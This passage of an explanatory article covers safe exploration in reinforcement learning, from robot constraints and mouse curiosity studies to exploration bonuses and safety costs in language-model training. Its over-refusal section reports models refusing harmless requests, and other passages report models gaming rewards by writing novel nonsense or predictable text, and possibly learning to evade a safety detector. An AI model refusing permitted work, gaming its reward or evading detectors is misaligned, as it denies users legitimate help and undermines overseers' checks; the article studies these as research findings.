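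The risk-averse agent judged cost by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If a route has a cost of 100 on five trips out of 100 and zero on the rest, its average cost is 5, but its average over the worst ten trips is 50.

McCarthy and colleagues kept this measure and changed how the agent explores. Their method picks exploratory actions by

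(estimated reward + uncertainty) − λ × (estimated CVaR of cost − uncertainty),

where designers can weight each uncertainty term, and λ adjusts itself like a Lagrange multiplier. The agent thus gives unfamiliar actions the benefit of the doubt on both counts, and in the maze it found the long route. The price is that it will sometimes try an action that turns out to be as costly as it first seemed.

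### A bonus inside a safety limit

With a safety constraint, the agent does not have to weigh the two drives against each other. It first rules out plans that could be too dangerous, then picks the most informative of the rest, so no bonus, however large, can make it choose a plan it has ruled out.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) does this with a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. A policy passes if its total cost stays within the budget under the worst model that still fits the data. Suppose the budget is 25. A policy with a predicted cost of 10 ± 5 passes, and one with 18 ± 12 fails, because its cost could be 30. The agent explores with the policies that pass, choosing those that lead to the most uncertain states. What it learns there may narrow the second prediction to 18 ± 5, and that policy then passes too. The same uncertainty acts as a bonus in the reward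 and as a penalty in the safety test. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent drops the bonus and turns to its task.

In two tests, with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke them, as did a curious agent with no constraint. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. On harder tasks with camera images, it first needed 200,000 steps of practice without limits, which made up less than 5% of its data. After that, it broke the limits much less than the other methods. In three tasks with sparse rewards, it did far better than an agent that explored only for extrinsic reward, and went over the limit once.

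SOOPER, a 2026 method from the same group, starts from a policy that is already known to be safe but performs poorly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, have the agent check before each action that

cost so far + pessimistic future cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy < budget.

If the budget is 25, an agent with a cost so far of 12 and a pessimistic future cost of 10 may act, because the total is 22. If its cost so far is 18 and its pessimistic future cost is 9, the total of 27 exceeds the budget and the safe policy takes over. The pessimistic cost includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, so the safe policy takes over sooner in unfamiliar places.

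The agent plans inside its learned model, where it gets a bonus for uncertainty. A simulated episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can do better by itself. Unlike ActSafe, it pursues its task and explores at the same time.

SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training in all five tasks where the simulator used to prepare the safe policy differed from the real dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy, again without exceeding the limit. Their guarantee, like ActSafe's, bounds the expected total cost of an episode. They leave limits on the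 probability of entering particular states to future work.

Researchers have also constrained agents that have no task. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the agent tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the environment and is penalized for any breach of its constraints. The penalty grows with the square of the breach, so very small breaches are barely penalized.

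*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) proposes an algorithm that explores aggressively in the early episodes, on the grounds that what it learns makes most later episodes safer. The paper proves an upper limit on total violations that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so running 100 times as many episodes raises the limit only tenfold. This approach is reasonable if the early violations cause only minor damage, but not if any of them could be fatal.

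A penalty can widen exploration if it stops an agent from wasting its attempts. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two language-model agents that differed only in whether they were penalized for actions the environment doesn't allow. The penalty was 1/40 the size of the reward for success. The agent with the penalty explored more widely during training and later succeeded more often. After its first invalid action in an episode, it made an average of 4.65 more invalid actions on one set of tests, compared with 9.87 for the agent without the penalty. On another set, the averages were 5.09 and 10.12.

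### Mice and a new object

Animals also have to balance curiosity against fear, since something new may be useful or deadly. Akiti and co-authors placed an unfamiliar object near one corner of an arena the mice already knew. The mice first approached it cautiously, with their noses towards the object and their tails behind them. Some later approached more confidently and let their tails come closer to it than their noses.

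Shen and Dayan (2025) analysed 26 of these mice in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. They classed 12 as brave because these mice switched to confident approach, visited often for a while and then lost interest. Five intermediate mice also switched but didn't lose interest. The nine timid mice never switched, but they kept coming back for short, cautious visits.

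Their model treats each mouse as a learner that weighs a bonus against an imagined predator. The bonus comes from a pool that drains while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is away. It drains faster during confident visits, because a mouse that isn't watching for predators can pay more attention to the object. The danger is the probability that a predator has noticed the mouse by step τ of a visit:

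h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ),

where each θ is the mouse's estimate of the added risk at that step. If θ₂ is 0.2 and θ₃ is 0.1, the risk of a three-step visit is 0.28. Suppose several safe two-step visits lower θ₂ to 0.05. The risk of a three-step visit then drops to 0.145, although the mouse has never made one. In this way short visits can lead to longer ones. The model mouse also judges outcomes by CVaR, and each mouse has its own degree of risk aversion.

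The fitted risk of a two-step visit was similar in all three groups, averaging 0.22 for brave mice and 0.28 for timid ones. The groups differed more in their beliefs about longer visits. Timid mice started with a higher estimate of the risk of longer visits and held it more firmly. They made only short visits, so they learned little about long ones, and their curiosity faded before their fear did. A false fear can keep an agent off a good route in the same way, but here the refilling pool keeps bringing the mouse back. The model predicts that even timid mice would eventually approach confidently, but the experiment was too short to show this.

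The fits don't establish that timid mice are more averse to risk. A mouse that expects danger behaves almost the same here as one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so Shen and Dayan couldn't separate the two. Differences in expected danger, but not in risk aversion alone, were enough to fit all the behaviour the model captured. Even with the flexibility of nine adjustable parameters for each mouse, the model can't reproduce the behaviour of mice whose visits became shorter over time.

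Nine other mice met a familiar object in a setting where they hadn't seen it before. Eight of them behaved like the brave mice and one like the intermediate ones. Compared with brave mice that met a new object, they had lower fitted estimates of danger and smaller pools of curiosity, so familiarity seems to reduce both drives.

Akiti and co-authors explain the differences between mice more simply. In their account, a mouse learns from experience how threatening the object is, much as Q-learning learns values, and doesn't plan. Timid mice start with a higher estimate of the threat. Akiti and co-authors link this estimate to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. When they destroyed the dopamine neurons that lead there, mice spent more time near the object and switched to confident approach sooner. Shen and Dayan's model can accommodate this result if those neurons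 determine how much danger a mouse expects or how heavily it weighs that danger. Mice without those neurons were still interested in the object, so the drive to explore may depend on a different part of the brain.

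## Bonuses and penalties in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a model as an agent whose state is the text so far, whose action is the next token, and whose policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. When the model works alone, each action adds a token to the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. The difficulty is the number of possible texts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different sequences of only three tokens.

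In mathematics and programming, the extrinsic reward often comes only once, when a program checks the final answer. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

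### Why training narrows the range of answers

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(y) log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability of output y. Suppose a model uses three methods for a problem with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.49 bits. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, it drops to 0.56 bits.

According to a derivation in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), entropy falls when the outputs that are already likely gain the most probability. This happens easily because a model samples its likely answers most often and so has the most chances to reinforce them. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall to continued training on tokens that the model has already mastered. When the researchers left those tokens out, entropy rose. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays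 the fall in entropy but doesn't prevent it.

Low entropy is harmless if the model has dropped only bad answers. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of 64, pass@1 is 3% and pass@32 is 75%. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. One that solves every question a fifth of the time scores 20% on pass@1 but 99.9% on pass@32.

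Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared how many training questions models had solved during training and before it, after the same number of attempts. The models in training had solved more questions at first but eventually fell behind. They also gave fewer different answers to questions they had never solved. GRPO, the training algorithm, makes no direct update on those questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

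Ordinary training does not always lower pass@k. In later tests by Punjwani and Goldblum (*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, 2026), it raised pass@64 for all three models, in one case from 56.5% to 60.1%.

### Counting final answers

Although a model can write a vast number of solutions, Song and colleagues found that these led to fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. An ordinary table can hold that many counts. Song and colleagues added this bonus to the advantage:

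exploration bonus = c × min(1, 1/√N(x, a)),

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. The weight c was 0.1 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.2 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. The update skipped the tokens of the final answer itself, so the model couldn't collect the bonus just by attaching an odd number to its usual reasoning.

They trained each model on an easier and a harder set of questions and tested it on competition mathematics. These are the best pass@1 scores, averaged over three runs:

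| Model and training questions | No bonus | Count bonus | Count bonus minus a constant | Penalty for repeated answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, easier | 23.1% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama, harder | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, easier | 38.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen, harder | 40.3% | 39.7% | 41.9% | 41.3% |

The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but lowered three of the four test scores. A bonus of 1/√n is usually justified on the grounds that an average of noisy rewards becomes reliable only after many visits. But a wrong answer to a mathematics question is wrong every time, so the model learns little from repeating it.

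Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive term until its fourth appearance and a negative one after that. On the easier questions the constant was 1, so the term was never positive and only penalized repetition. It is not obvious why subtracting a constant helps, since in theory it leaves the average update unchanged. The modified version also dropped the term whenever every answer in a group was correct.

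The penalty in the last column of the table is the share of the group made up of other copies of the same answer. If five of eight answers agree, each of the five loses 4/8 before weighting. At the end of training, pass@32 was higher with this penalty than with no bonus in all four cases, and the largest gain was from 36.2% to 41.0%. Rewarding answers that are unique in the group, which looks like the same idea with the sign reversed, brought no meaningful improvement.

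Exploration bonuses also did not meaningfully improve Llama's test scores when it trained on 996 questions that the untrained models had failed to solve in 512 attempts. The bonuses did lead it to solve more of those training questions.

### Rewarding a model for its own uncertainty

Counting whole solutions is harder than counting answers. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried sorting solutions into cells by a numerical summary of their text, but most landed in the same or neighbouring cells. They turned instead to the model's own probabilities:

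B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token t | earlier text),

where T is the number of tokens. B is large when the model has written something it considered unlikely. The reward for the answer becomes

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

and GRPO computes the advantage from this total. The weight ω falls during training, α sets the scale of B, and κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the extrinsic reward r.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 2. A correct answer with B = 0.2 gets 1.2, and one with B = 0.7 gets 1.5 because the bonus is capped at 0.5. Wrong answers with the same values of B get −0.8 and −0.5. The reward is therefore highest for unusual correct answers and lowest for confident mistakes.

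With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one of these tests, the 2024 AIME, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. When the bonus's weight ω was held constant, the average stayed at 48.2%. Keeping the weight high and then dropping it suddenly gave the best result.

Dai and colleagues also tried a version of ensemble disagreement. They trained several value estimates on different samples of the data and added their standard deviation, again capped, to the advantage in PPO. The average rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but hardly changed with two.

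### Novelty in a separate model

Punjwani and Goldblum applied random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty by a predictor's error, to a language model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a solution and added 0.5 times the prediction error to the reward, but only if the answer was correct. When they rewarded novelty in wrong answers too, training became unstable because the model could get more reward by writing novel nonsense. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also gives its bonus only to correct answers, but measures their novelty by how improbable they are under a frozen earlier version of the model.

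Even with that restriction, adding the bonus directly to the reward slightly lowered mathematics scores. The models also scored below their starting level on tests of general abilities such as knowledge and following instructions. The extrinsic reward covers only mathematics, so it can't correct losses in other abilities.

Punjwani and Goldblum therefore gave exploration to a separate copy of the model:

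1. The explorer trains with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A second copy, the student, learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student then trains on correctness alone.

All versions in this table had the same budget of 300 training steps. The scores are average pass@1 on five mathematics tests, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster:

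| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with bonus | Separate explorer, one round | Several rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 34.8% |

Unlike the explorer, the student did not lose general abilities. The 2004 playroom agent used a similar separation, in which surprise affected what the agent practised but not the skills it stored. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from novelty, because the student also learns from filtered solutions and the DAPO model doesn't. An explorer with no bonus would be a fairer control.

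### A penalty that widens exploration

Language models also act as agents that use tools or move through simulated worlds. They can get stuck repeating actions, so a simple penalty is useful. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* subtracts 1/40 of the success reward for each observation that repeats an earlier one in the episode. A second invalid action is therefore penalized too, because it returns the same standard error message as the first. An episode with ten repeats loses a quarter of the success reward. Among episodes of equal length, smaller penalties mean more distinct observations.

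After 100 training steps on household tasks in a text-based world, an agent penalised for returning to familiar states repeated an observation in 37.0% of its steps, compared with 59.3% for an otherwise identical agent without the penalty. In unfamiliar scenes, the penalised agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the other agent. The penalty promotes exploration here because it applies to familiar states, whereas the penalties used in offline learning apply to unfamiliar ones.

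### Rewards for confidence

Some researchers reward a model for being sure of itself and also call this reward intrinsic. It needs no answer key. One version pays

(1/T) Σ log π(token t | earlier text),

which is exactly Dai and colleagues' bonus with the sign reversed. Another rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts. Such rewards narrow the range of answers further, where an exploration bonus is supposed to widen it.

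Intrinsic rewards can raise a language model's scores. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model only for its own certainty and matched the mathematics scores of GRPO trained with correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains don't last. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, at first did about as well as it did with an answer key, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

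The mathematics of the majority reward explains both phases. If the majority answer has probability p, the policy that is best for this reward gives it

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.64 and then 0.83. Actual updates are smaller but go the same way, whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 single problems with a related confidence reward, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

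The model can also exploit each reward in a different way. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but lets the model raise its reward by repeating predictable text. Training on at most 128 problems avoided collapse, apparently because the model changed less overall.

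### A cost for harmful output

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and a second network learns from their choices to predict which response they would prefer. Its output serves as the reward. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, as in the constrained methods for robots. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a Lagrange multiplier, subtracting the weighted cost from each response's reward before an ordinary PPO update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model stays within the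 limit.

A cost model estimates how harmful a response is, while a fear model estimates whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. The cost model is also trained on human judgements, so nobody has to be harmed to train it.

Training on comparisons between responses can make a cost model inaccurate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that even when both responses are harmless, the training method must give one a higher cost. The cost model may then react to alarming words regardless of context. It gave two safe responses costs of 0.80 and 0.70, which classed both as unsafe. A replacement trained as a classifier gave them 0.05 and 0.35.

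Designers can also subtract the score of a separate detector, such as a classifier for dangerous text, from the reward. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a language model to judge a tool-using agent's whole sequence of actions, and its verdict on safety forms part of the agent's reward. A model trained with any such penalty may learn to evade the detector instead of giving up the dangerous behaviour.

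Researchers have also applied the penalty for unfamiliarity to language models. A common way to improve answers is to generate several and let a reward model choose the best, but the reward model may overrate an unfamiliar answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses RND's prediction error to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, without retraining the language model, and reports that this can work well.

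### Over-refusal

A model trained to avoid harm may also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models refuse too much after safety training. One method in the paper refused most harmful requests but also many more harmless ones, while another refused fewer harmless requests but gave little protection.

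Models that refuse more often are not reliably safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Many of the mistaken refusals concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive topics, which suggests that the models reacted to wording rather than intent.

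In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 prompts about biological research in May 2026. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They scored each model by subtracting its rate of mistaken refusals from its rate of correct ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

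None of these studies isolates the effect of a penalty during training. But over-refusal resembles the false fear that keeps an agent off a safe road, and GRPO could preserve it in the same way. If all eight sampled responses to a harmless question are refusals with equal rewards, every advantage is zero, so training on them doesn't correct the mistake.

### Predicting danger for language-model agents

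No published work seems to give language-model agents an equivalent of a persistent fear model that keeps training on stored catastrophes and lowers the agent's reward. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* describes an agent with a memory of dangerous approaches, but that agent is not a language model.

The methods most similar to a fear model predict danger while an agent is working. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent's situation by the data it has seen, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It calculates the probability that the agent will eventually break a safety rule. If at each step an agent has a 5% chance of a violation, a 15% chance of finishing safely and an 80% chance of staying in the same situation, that probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. A fear model estimates a similar probability, but only over a fixed number of steps.

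*DreamGuard* (2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action and can hold or block that action. The predictors in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) estimate the risk at one exact future step, whereas a fear radius covers every step up to its limit. These systems act as guards and do not change the agent's reward, so the agent may still need them after training.

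The forgetting that motivated intrinsic fear could also affect language models. Punjwani and Goldblum's models lost some general ability while training on a reward that covered only mathematics. Caution that a model has learned might fade in the same way if the reward does not cover it. A fear model would need recorded catastrophes and a program that recognises them, which is easier to provide for a deleted file than for bad advice.
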